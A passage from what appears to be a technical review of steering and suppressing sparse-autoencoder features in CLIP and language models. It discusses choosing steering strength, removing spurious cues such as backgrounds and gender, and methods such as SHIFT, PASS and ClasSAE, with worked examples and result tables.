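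Features with similar decoder directions were not always related in meaning. A feature for strong frustration or anger had a neighbour for profanity, but a feature for medical test results had one for punctuation marks, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. A similar decoder direction is therefore a reason to test a feature, but not enough reason to include it.

The same experiments help show whether selected features steer better than a plain difference of means computed without an SAE, a question VS2++ left open. Before Liu, Wang and Zou added any neighbours, the SAE methods beat the plain difference in 20 of 24 comparisons. On toxicity with Llama 2 7B, for example, selecting features by their difference in mean activation gave a success rate of 80.8%, compared with 67.9% for the plain difference. All four exceptions were on the knowledge task with Gemma 2 2B.

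Some of these gains may come from stronger steering. On the sentiment task with Llama 2 7B, selection by mean activation raised success from 45.0% to 59.7% but lowered the fluency score from 4.37 to 3.98. A method based on mutual information reached 65.6% with a fluency score of 4.26, so better selection probably explains part of the gain.

Decoder directions also give some indication of how strongly a feature needs to be steered. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder directions were close to those of other features generally needed smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds about 4 units along the other, which helps if both features support the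 same behaviour. The pattern predicts which features need less steering, but not how much they need. It was weaker in deep layers and did not hold fully for every model.

For a linear classifier, such overlap needs no separate treatment because the push $g_i$ already includes everything the direction $d_i$ adds. Overlap could matter more in earlier CLIP layers, where a close neighbour might also belong to the rival class. The overlap would then weaken the correction.

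### Choosing the strength

Steering doesn't change the answer if it is too weak, and it erases the original content if it is too strong. For example, steering with the hair feature left the sentence unchanged at low strength, while at high strength the model only repeated the word "hair".

In CLIP, too much steering makes an image's activation look like the decoder direction. Suppose an activation has length 10 and we add a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. With a coefficient of 1, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original. The similarity falls to 0.71 with a coefficient of 10 and to 0.07 with a coefficient of 150. Rescaling the result to the activation's original length, as VS2 does, doesn't restore the similarity.

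Even a small increase in a feature can cause a misclassification without badly distorting the activations. The wheel feature raises the margin by 0.3 per unit, so image A, a tractor with a margin of −0.1, needs an increase of just over 0.33 to be classified correctly. A photograph of a lawn mower with a margin of −0.4 is misclassified as a "tractor" if the same feature rises by more than 1.33. An increase between these values corrects the tractor without changing the mower's classification.

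The best steering strength differs between features. Arad and colleagues chose the strength with the best ratio of listed tokens to perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under another language model. As a multiple of the prompt's highest activation, this strength was 1.6 for a feature about crime, 4 for one about profiles and 6 for one about activism. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature, trying values from 100 to 575.

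Steering vectors of similar length can also differ in how much they degrade the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares sets of three features in a language model, using the same coefficient and nearly the same total vector length for each set. The share of degenerate texts ranged from 4.2% to 54.2%. The set with the most degenerate texts never produced the effect under study, while the set with the fewest produced it in 9.7% of texts. A large change in the output therefore doesn't prove that a feature controls the intended concept, and steering other features by the same amount is a good control.

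Comparing features or methods at the same coefficient can therefore be misleading. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead adjusts the strength until each method changes the model's output probabilities by the same amount, then measures how much of that change goes in the intended direction. For CLIP, one could match the overall change in class probabilities and compare the change in the margin.

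There is less evidence on how steering affects image quality. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steers features in UnCLIP, which generates pictures from CLIP embeddings. In its examples, steering ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisier pictures than steering features from the SAE variant it proposes. This noise would be a warning sign for a classifier too, although a noisy picture can still have the right label.

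Gradients can narrow the search for a good steering strength because they usually show whether to raise or lower a feature, leaving only the amount to tune. In the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, the gradient had the same sign as the effect of steering for 753 of 756 feature-task pairs when they moved the feature by two standard deviations, and for 712 pairs when they moved it by ten.

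For CLIP, one can tune the steering strength on held-out images by counting both the mistakes that steering corrects and the new ones it causes. These images should include lawn mowers and other classes that CLIP might confuse with tractors, because a strength that makes CLIP label every image a tractor would get a perfect score on tractors alone.

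## Spurious features: when to suppress what a classifier uses

On image B, the tractor in a large field, setting the grass feature to zero moves the margin from −0.7 to +0.5, which changes CLIP's prediction to "tractor". Attribution shows that the grass feature pushes the prediction towards "lawn mower", but it would show the same for a feature that detects a mower's grass-collecting box. We would want to keep the box feature, because the box is part of the mower, while the grass is only part of the setting.

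A feature is spurious if the classifier uses it, or could use it, but it isn't part of what defines the class. Such a feature may predict the class well and have a large effect on the output. It causes mistakes on images that have the feature but not the class, or the class but not the feature, and such images may be too rare to lower overall accuracy much.

### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers divide the test images into groups by class and cue, and report accuracy on the group the classifier does worst on. Suppose a test set has 100 images of tractors and 100 of mowers, each labeled by whether grass fills most of the image.

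| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors, little grass | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Tractors, mostly grass | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Mowers, little grass | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Mowers, mostly grass | 90 | 81 | 90% |

Overall accuracy is 170 out of 200, or 85%, but worst-group accuracy is 30%. If a change to the classifier makes it classify six more tractors in fields correctly and six more mowers on grass incorrectly, overall accuracy stays at 85% while worst-group accuracy doubles to 60%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also reports the unweighted average of the group accuracies, which shows whether a gain for one group came with losses for the others. The worst group is often small, so its accuracy is noisy, and in this example a single image changes it by five points.

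### Why class labels are not enough

Suppose the SAE has a "ploughed soil" feature that, like the wheel feature, fires on 85 of 100 tractors and 5 of 100 mowers, with the same strength and the same push of +0.3. Association scores, ablation and attribution would rate the two features equally. Class labels can't separate them either, because both predict the label equally well, so we need other information to tell which one is spurious.

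Group labels are the most direct way to identify spurious features. If we know which photographs show soil, we can look for features that activate on the soil rather than the tractor. We can also use a contrast set, made of pairs of images that differ only in the spurious cue. Finally, a person can look at what activates each feature and decide whether the classifier should use it.

Group labels and the human judge both have substitutes that take less human effort. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses a vision-language model to infer the group labels from text descriptions of the cue, so someone still has to name the cue. *SAGE* (2026) groups images by the similarity of their CLIP features. On two benchmarks with known cues, 94% of the images in Waterbirds and 98% in CelebA were in a cluster where most images shared their value of the cue. The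 match was weaker on a third dataset with four cues. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) replaces the human judge with a language model. It describes 4,096 directions in CLIP's weights in words, has GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each concerns background or location, and removes those rated 3 or higher.

### Suppressing a known cue in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues, who proposed the steerability score, also tested whether suppressing SAE features makes CLIP rely less on a known cue. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. Joseph and colleagues used its gender labels as the classes and blond hair as the unwanted cue. Their method has four steps:

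1. Split the training images by whether the cue is present.
2. At one layer of CLIP, select every feature whose mean activation is higher by more than a threshold $\tau$ when the cue is present.
3. Set these features to zero and measure accuracy on validation images, for values of $\tau$ from 0.000001 to 1.
4. Choose the best threshold and measure accuracy on test images.

Step 2 again uses the difference in mean activation, but for the cue instead of the class. Joseph and colleagues chose the threshold in two ways. In the strict version, they maximized overall and worst-group accuracy together. In the relaxed version, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the layer and SAE with the highest worst-group accuracy.

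| | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 92.78 | 77.78 | 68.81 | 22.43 |
| Strict | 93.61 | 81.11 | 68.99 | 24.61 |
| Relaxed | 94.72 | 86.67 | 70.07 | 36.60 |

Under the strict rule, zeroing random features never improved worst-group accuracy. Zeroing neurons selected in the same way as the SAE features raised it to at most 78.89% on CelebA and didn't change it on Waterbirds. Under the relaxed rule, zeroing neurons brought it to 80.56% on CelebA, well below the 86.67% for SAE features. So the SAE features isolated the cues better than the neurons did.

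The strict gain on Waterbirds is small, however, at 2.18 points. CLIP still misclassifies three out of four images in the worst group. The percentages are consistent with a group of 642 images, which would mean that suppression corrected a net 14. Only one of the three kinds of SAE improved accuracy on the worst group, and only at five of the twelve layers. The SAE trained on Waterbirds images made no difference at any layer. Joseph and colleagues appear to have chosen the layer and SAE with the best test results, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new data.

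The gain may be small because the method splits the images by background, and about 95% of the backgrounds in the training data match the bird. Suppose there are 100 waterbirds, 95 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 5 of them on water. A feature for webbed feet that fires with strength 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird has a mean of 0.95 on the water images and 0.05 on the land images. The difference is 0.90, nearly as large as the 1.00 for a feature that detects the water itself. A threshold that removes the water feature will probably remove the webbed-feet feature too. Comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land would avoid this, since the difference for webbed feet would be 0 and the difference for water would still be 1.

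Also, the rule as written selects only features that are more active with a water background. A waterbird on land is more likely to be misclassified because of features for forest or grass, which the rule doesn't suppress. Joseph and colleagues' examples include land backgrounds too, so they may have applied the rule in both directions.

Methods without an SAE have achieved more on this benchmark. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the embeddings of the same CLIP version, ViT-B/32, into 50 concepts. Removing the background concepts improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. It isn't clear whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative one, but the strict SAE result is smaller either way, at 2.18 points or 9.7%. For a trained linear probe, whitening the activations (rescaling them so that all directions vary equally and independently) raised worst-group accuracy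 on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* attributes the gain to a weaker preference for simple features, which are not always the spurious ones. On a language benchmark, whitening made no clear difference.

The best layers for Waterbirds were 2 and 5, while those for CelebA were 7, 8 and 9. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues like backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, before CLIP mixes them with other information, and that local cues like hair colour are easier to isolate in later ones. This is plausible, but two datasets are limited evidence.

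### Misleading text and skewed image searches

CLIP can read text in images, so writing "tiger" on a photograph may make the model classify it as a tiger. This is called a typographic attack, and it allows an almost perfect contrast set. Joseph and colleagues added misleading text to copies of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then selected the features in CLIP's last layer that were more active on the copies than on the originals. Both sets showed the same objects, so the features for those objects largely cancelled out. The team then added every feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected feature, which brought the total to 495 of 49,152 features, about 1%.

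The table compares zeroing these features with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before each class name. Each column shows the share of images CLIP classified correctly in one of three collections of attacked images.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Zeroing SAE features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
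| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Suppression alone was about as good as Defense-Prefix on two collections and somewhat worse on the third, where combining the two worked best. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points. This result is better than the one on Waterbirds, probably in part because the contrast set was cleaner.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang et al., 2026) applies suppression to image search. CLIP may return mostly men when someone searches a set of faces for "a photo of a CEO". For each gender, age group or race, the method finds the features that fire on at least 90% of that group's images but not on 90% of any other group's. It zeroes the one with the highest mean activation and mixes the reconstruction with the original activation. With CLIP ViT-B/16, changing the image encoder this way lowered a measure of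 gender imbalance in searches by occupation from 33.5 to 21.5, and changing the text encoder lowered it to 16.2. The best competing method reached 10.2. For stereotyped descriptions, changing the text encoder lowered the imbalance from 32.5 to 8.1, slightly better than that competing method. For searches by activity, changing the image encoder did not help.

The selection rule is crude because it would count a feature that fires on 91% of women and 89% of men as specific to women. A rule based on the difference in firing frequency would exclude that feature.

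### SHIFT: a person decides

Marks and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT for cases where there are no examples in which the cue and the class disagree. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, by training a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the label perfectly and the labels gave no basis for favouring profession over gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

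The classifier was a logistic regression on activations of Pythia-70M, averaged over the words of a biography. Marks and colleagues then applied SHIFT as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of zeroing each SAE feature on the classifier's confidence in the training label, using integrated gradients, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67 features from SAEs at many points in the model.
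2. Have a person inspect each of the 67, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most when it is zeroed.
3. Zero the features that this person considers irrelevant to the task. There were 55 of them.
4. Optionally, retrain the logistic regression on the same biased training set, with these features still at zero.

One of the removed features fired on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. One of the retained features fired on words like "nurse" and "RN". The effect estimate left the person only 67 features to review, and the person separated gender from profession, which the labels did not do.

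The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier predicted the profession that went with the person's gender in training, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keywords, no SAE | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
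| 55 neurons chosen with test-set labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The keyword baseline represents each biography by its similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those similarities. SHIFT did better, and with retraining it nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The features the person chose worked as well as those selected using gender labels, and better for the worst group. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT with neurons because almost none were interpretable.

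This is the clearest case in which knowing what a feature means improved a classifier. But the test had only two professions and one obvious cue, and the language model was very small.

### Larger models and simpler methods

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also tests the paper's own method, CircuitLasso, which trains an L1-penalised classifier directly on the SAE features of one layer. A person then reviews the features with large weights, and the method zeroes the ones related to gender.

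| Method | 2B, profession | 2B, worst group | 9B, profession | 9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Keywords, no SAE | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

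With retraining, both SAE methods matched the classifier trained on balanced data. CircuitLasso needed about two minutes of compute on the 9B model, compared with 18 for SHIFT, not counting the person's time. But retrained SHIFT's advantage over keywords shrank on larger models. For the worst group, it was 21 points ahead on Pythia-70M, 6 points ahead on the 2B model, and slightly behind on the 9B model. When someone can list words that describe the classes, an SAE may add little.

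Suppression without retraining was much weaker on the Gemma models. The figures for the 2B model suggest that this was because the classifier, though it no longer followed gender, now favoured one profession. Yin and colleagues report a gender figure of 51.6% after SHIFT. If this is again the share of predictions that match gender, and the four groups are equally large, then the classifier did worst on either female professors or male nurses and was right about the other of the two 99% of the time.

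Zeroing grass has a similar side effect. Its average activation is 5.55, so setting it to zero raises the average margin by about 0.56 and makes CLIP favour tractors in general. Setting grass to its average would remove the cue without this shift. But image B would then have a margin of

$$-0.5 - 0.555 + 1.0 \approx -0.06$$

and CLIP would still narrowly get it wrong. Retraining solves the problem by finding a new balance between the classes. Zero-shot CLIP has no bias term to retrain, so someone who suppresses a common feature in it should check whether the mistakes have merely moved to the other class. This shift may matter less when a cue contributes little on average. For attention outputs in CLIP that carry spurious cues, *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found no difference between zeroing them and setting them to their average.

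One can suppress features during training as well as afterwards. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation* removes unwanted SAE features while fine-tuning a language model, so the model has to learn the task from other information. The model learned the intended rule in 13 of 17 cases, far more than when random features were removed. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that this approach can work even when all the training data contains the spurious cue.

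### The spurious-correlation test in SAEBench

SHIFT also became the basis of a test for SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the person's part, either with a language model as judge or with a probe trained to predict the cue. SAEBench uses the probe. It zeroes the $n$ features with the largest attribution to the gender probe, then measures how well the biased profession classifier does on balanced data. Karvonen and colleagues compare this accuracy with the accuracy before ablation and with that of a probe trained directly on the intended label:

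$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means ablation recovered all the lost accuracy. By this formula, SHIFT's result on Pythia-70M without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. The automated test gives much lower scores. On a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin measured 0.17 after removing 10 features and 0.35 after removing 500.

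Chanin advises against using this test to compare SAEs. On artificial activations, a perfect SAE that contained the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64 at 500 features. For two of four SAEs, the score with 10 features removed fell as training went on.

A likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one feature to represent the cue. When the test removes 10 or 500 features, the others are unrelated to the cue, so removing them can't help and may do harm. In a worse SAE, each feature contains a bit of the cue, so removing many of them helps. These failures make the test a poor measure of SAE quality, but they don't show that suppressing well-chosen features fails.

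### What suppression can break or miss

A spurious feature may still carry useful information. In the tractor example, the wheel feature fires on 5 of the 100 mowers. Such a mower on grass has a margin of −0.5 − 0.6 + 0.6 = −0.5, so CLIP classifies it correctly. Setting the grass feature to zero raises the margin to +0.1, and CLIP calls the mower a tractor. Grass was misleading on image B, but here it kept the answer right. Whether to remove a spurious feature depends on where people will use the classifier. An app for birdwatchers may benefit from treating water as evidence for a waterbird, but a survey of birds outside their usual habitats should not treat it that way.

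The decision is harder when one feature combines the cue with the class. A feature for gulls at sea might also carry the general gull direction through absorption, so zeroing it would remove both the sea and gull components. It would be better to subtract only the sea component from the feature's decoder direction.

The cue may also remain in unselected features or in the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, this error made up 1% to 15% of the variance. The usual procedure adds the error back after ablation, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does in its version of the SAEBench test, so any gender information in it stays available to the classifier. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reduces the problem by training additional SAEs for rare concepts. On the biography task, their features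 accounted for some of a general SAE's error.

Retraining on biased data is a good test for such remnants. In SHIFT's training set, gender still predicted the label perfectly, so any remaining trace of gender would have helped the retrained classifier predict the label. Its predictions matched gender only 52% of the time, so little usable information about gender can have remained. Nobody has reported the same test for the Waterbirds experiment. Joseph and colleagues suppressed features at one layer at a time in that experiment, and later layers may have been able to reconstruct the background from the remaining information.

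Finally, the person who judges the features can be wrong. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were. Features that mattered for the biography classifier scored 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random features and 36.0 for the most influential neurons. But the raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. People can therefore rate a feature as highly interpretable and still describe it wrongly.

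An image feature labelled "grass" might actually respond to the colour green, so removing it would also affect green tractors. A few images that break the usual pairing of cue and class are enough to catch the worst of these labelling errors. If zeroing the feature makes CLIP less accurate on tractors in fields, the label is probably wrong or incomplete.

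## Training features or weights for the task

Choosing which features to amplify or suppress works only if the SAE has learned suitable ones. The alternative is to use labels earlier, either to learn a weight for each feature or to train the SAE so that its features match the classes.

### Masks, weights and losses

A hard mask keeps some features and removes the rest:

$$c_i' = m_i c_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

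The class masks that Lim and colleagues built from firing frequencies are an example. A continuous weight vector gives each feature its own factor:

$$c_i' = w_i c_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Masks and weights leave the SAE unchanged. A changed training loss alters the features themselves, by adding a term that depends on the task to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \|x - \tilde{x}\|^2 + \mu\, L_{task}$$

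Weights can come from a formula or from training. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) lists many methods that calculate them from contrasts between datasets, as VS2++ does. Training instead adjusts the weights until a classifier makes fewer mistakes on labelled images. In the linear formula, the margin becomes

$$m_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i g_i$$

Suppose training triples the weights of the wheel and cab features and leaves the others at 1. The margin rises from −0.1 to +1.9 on image A and from −0.7 to +1.3 on image B, the tractor in the large field. A mower with only the grass feature active stays at −1.1. The same weights apply to every image, so using them doesn't require knowing the class at test time. However, a mower on grass with a large rear wheel moves from −0.5 to +0.7, so CLIP now misclassifies it as a tractor.

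A weight vector shared by all classes adds only 3,072 parameters to CLIP when the SAE has 3,072 features. A separate weight for each feature and class would take 307,200 parameters on CIFAR-100, and would amount to an ordinary linear classifier trained on SAE features.

Hard masks are difficult to learn because an entry that can only be 0 or 1 has no gradient. One solution is to learn a continuous mask with an L1 penalty, which drives many entries to zero. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) does this for the internal variables of an image generator, not an SAE, with tasks such as "wearing glasses" and "wearing a hat". In its example pictures, masks learned with the penalty isolated these attributes, while masks learned without it also changed irrelevant attributes such as colour.

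A hard mask can work very well if each feature matches a known concept. Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEVI* on artificial images of digits that varied in six attributes, such as colour and stroke thickness. They set each decoder direction to CLIP's text embedding for one value of one attribute, and trained only the encoder. Zeroing the three features for stroke thickness reduced CLIP's accuracy on thickness to about chance, while accuracy on the other five attributes stayed close to the original. But this SAE needed only 26 features, and the researchers knew all the concepts in advance, whereas no complete list of concepts exists for natural photographs.

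### Reweighting features by fine-tuning CLIP

Morelli and colleagues let the whole image encoder learn how to reweight the features. They fine-tune CLIP on labelled images, together with a linear classifier, and use a fixed SAE to restrict how the image representation may change. If $\Delta x$ and $\Delta c$ are the changes in an image's activation and features, the loss is

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda_1 \|\Delta x - W_{dec}\,\Delta c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p} \sum_{i\,:\,c_i = 0} |c_i^{new}|$$

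where $L_{class}$ is the usual classification loss and $p$ is the number of features. The second term penalises any change that the SAE's features cannot express. The third penalises features that were inactive on the image before fine-tuning. Features that were already active can change strength freely, so the cheapest way to improve classification is to reweight them. In one example, CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. Fine-tuning raised a "pirate ship" feature above the "schooner" feature, which stayed active but became weaker.

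The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a plain penalty on $\|\Delta x\|^2$, which needs no SAE. All results are for ViT-B/16. The altered versions of ImageNet include sketches and artistic renditions, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| | Zero-shot CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain penalty | SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.3% | 81.3% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
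| Average over four altered versions of ImageNet | 59.5% | 59.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| iWildCam under changed conditions, F1 score | 11.0 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 38.1 |
| Original features still active | 100% | 19% | 67% | 78% |

Labels helped a lot on ImageNet, but the SAE penalty scored only 0.1 points higher than the plain penalty, a gain Morelli and colleagues call marginal. The SAE penalty did better on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak and has more room to improve, though its score had a standard deviation of 1.6 across three training runs. The two penalties scored the same on a satellite-image benchmark.

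The SAE had a clearer effect on the features. It preserved more of the original features than the plain penalty did and concentrated activation on fewer of them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the original SAE had an FVU of 1.28, so it no longer described the model.

### PASS: pulling features towards the class average

Chatzoudis and colleagues change the SAE and leave CLIP alone. Their method, Prototype-Aligned Sparse Steering (PASS), trains the SAE with the loss

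$$L = \|x_n - \tilde{x}_n\|^2 + w_{aux}\,\|c_n - \bar{c}_{y_n}\|^2$$

where $c_n$ is the feature vector of image $n$ and $\bar{c}_{y_n}$ is the average feature vector of its class. The main experiments use $w_{aux} = 0.8$. After training, the method steers exactly as VS2 does, amplifying all active features equally. It uses labels only in training.

The extra term penalises differences among images of the same class. On image B, the features together contribute −0.2 to the margin. At the average activations for tractors, they would contribute −0.54 + 0.51 + 0.16 = +0.13, so amplifying them would help correct the mistake instead of making it worse.

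In the extreme case, the SAE would reconstruct every image as the average activation $\mu_y$ of its class. The steered activation, before rescaling, would then be

$$x' = x + a(\mu_y - b_{pre})$$

so VS2 would push each image towards the average member of its class. But the encoder doesn't receive the label of a test image. It has to infer the class from the activation, and a wrong guess pushes the image towards the wrong class. PASS at its limit is thus a trained classifier whose guess VS2 mixes with CLIP's own.

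The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and CLIP version | VS2 | VS2 with PASS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, B/32 | 64.52 | 70.64 | +6.12 |
| CIFAR-100, B/16 | 68.08 | 68.23 | +0.15 |
| CUB-200, B/32 | 52.69 | 52.97 | +0.28 |
| CUB-200, B/16 | 56.14 | 56.63 | +0.49 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, B/32 | 58.14 | 57.94 | −0.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, B/16 | 62.92 | 62.98 | +0.06 |

Only one of the six differences between PASS and VS2 is large. Chatzoudis and colleagues write that PASS beats VS2 on all datasets, but in their own results it does slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32. The gain on CIFAR-100 almost disappears with ViT-B/16, where PASS does only about as well as a plain vote among CLIP's nearest labelled images, which scored 68.0% in Doerrich and colleagues' tests.

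The gains may be small partly because the loss makes each class more uniform without moving different classes apart. All beetles could get similar features, and so could all cockroaches, while the average features of the two classes stayed nearly the same. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that classes with many shared features need richer guidance, perhaps with several prototypes per class.

### The price in reconstruction

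Making images of the same class more alike discards differences between them, so reconstruction gets worse. Chatzoudis and colleagues varied $w_{aux}$ on CIFAR-100 to measure the trade-off.

| $w_{aux}$ | FVU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 68.80% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 70.40% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 70.61% |
| 2.0 | 0.57 | 70.76% |

The table lists the model as ViT-B/16, but its accuracies do not match the main results for that model. At $w_{aux} = 0.8$, the table implies an accuracy of about 70.5%, while the main result is 68.23%. The main result for ViT-B/32 is much closer, at 70.64%, so the table may name the wrong model. If it does, the smallest penalty weight added 4.3 points to VS2's accuracy, and a weight 20 times as large added only another 2.0. A small weight would then be the better choice for anyone who also wants to use the SAE to study the model.

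The trade-off also makes a high FVU less useful as a warning against steering. With PASS, part of the error is within-class variation that training removed on purpose, so an FVU of 0.57 can accompany the best accuracy in the table. An FVU threshold chosen for one kind of SAE therefore shouldn't be applied to the other.

### ClasSAE: assigning features to classes during training

PASS makes features more consistent within a class but does not record which features belong to which class. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) trains an SAE together with a table of assignments. The table $M$ has a row for each feature and a column for each class, and $M_{ic}$ gives how strongly feature $i$ belongs to class $c$, from 0 to 1.

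The total number of feature-class assignments is limited. In the experiments, each of the 16,384 features is assigned to an average of 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the split between features is learned during training. A specialised feature may be assigned to one class and a general feature to dozens. Without the limit, the SAE could assign every feature to every class, and the table would not show which features matter for which classes.

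For each image, the method calculates the share of active features that belong to a class:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i p_i\, M_{ic}$$

Here $K$ is the number of active features, and $p_i$ is close to 1 if feature $i$ is active and close to 0 otherwise. Both $p$ and $M$ come from a smooth version of TopK, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. Unlike ordinary TopK, the smooth version lets gradients pass through the selection of features, so training can change both the table and which features the encoder activates.

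If $y$ is the image's true class, the loss is

$$L = \|x - \tilde{x}\|^2 + \gamma L_{aux} + \mu\Big(-\frac{s_y}{\tau} + \log \sum_c e^{s_c/\tau}\Big)$$

where $L_{aux}$ is a standard term that revives dead features. The term in brackets is small when the true class has a higher share than the others. To classify a new image, one picks the class with the largest $s_c$.

In the tractor example, suppose that grass belongs to both classes and the other three features only to tractors. All four are active on image A, so the share is 4/4 for tractor and 1/4 for lawn mower, and ClasSAE predicts "tractor". It predicts the same for image B, because $s_c$ doesn't depend on how strongly a feature fires. But on a red mower in grass, where only grass and red paint are active, the shares are 2/2 for tractor and 1/2 for lawn mower. ClasSAE would get this image wrong, although CLIP classifies it correctly,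 with a margin of −1.1. Red paint counts as much as the cab because $s_c$ measures association and doesn't use CLIP's text embeddings.

Stępień and colleagues prove that a simpler loss, which only rewards a high $s_y$, would lead to a familiar selection rule. With a fixed encoder and a fixed number of active features, the best table assigns feature $i$ to class $c$ if

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ fires} \mid c)}{P(i \text{ fires})} > \log t - \log P(i \text{ fires})$$

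for some constant $t$. They describe this as a threshold on pointwise mutual information, the quantity on the left. But $P(i \text{ fires})$ cancels, which leaves $P(i \text{ fires} \mid c) > t$. This is the plain firing frequency within a class, a score that ranks grass first for tractors. The comparison with other classes in the full loss is therefore essential, and so is the training of the encoder.

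### ClasSAE against selection after training

Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet and compared it with ordinary SAEs, for which they calculated the table after training from pointwise mutual information. In the results below, "agreement" is an F1 score comparing the classes assigned to each feature on training images with those calculated from held-out images. The three versions of ClasSAE differ in how they keep the features sparse.

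| SAE | Variance unexplained | Agreement | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3.0% | 0.18 | 61.1% |
| BatchTopK | 2.7% | 0.35 | 0.2% |
| JumpReLU | 1.4% | 0.46 | 67.8% |
| Standard, with an L1 penalty | 10.1% | 0.68 | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE | 6.6% | 0.81 | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE Hard | 9.0% | 0.85 | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE L1 | 13.6% | 0.80 | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE with shuffled labels | 2.3% | 0.01 | 0.1% |

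Shuffling the labels is a good control because it keeps the loss the same but makes the classes meaningless. With shuffled labels, agreement and accuracy fell to almost nothing, while reconstruction was better than with real labels. The assignments therefore reflect the real classes, and fitting those classes makes reconstruction worse. As with PASS, the ClasSAE versions that reconstruct worse classify better, although they also differ in other ways.

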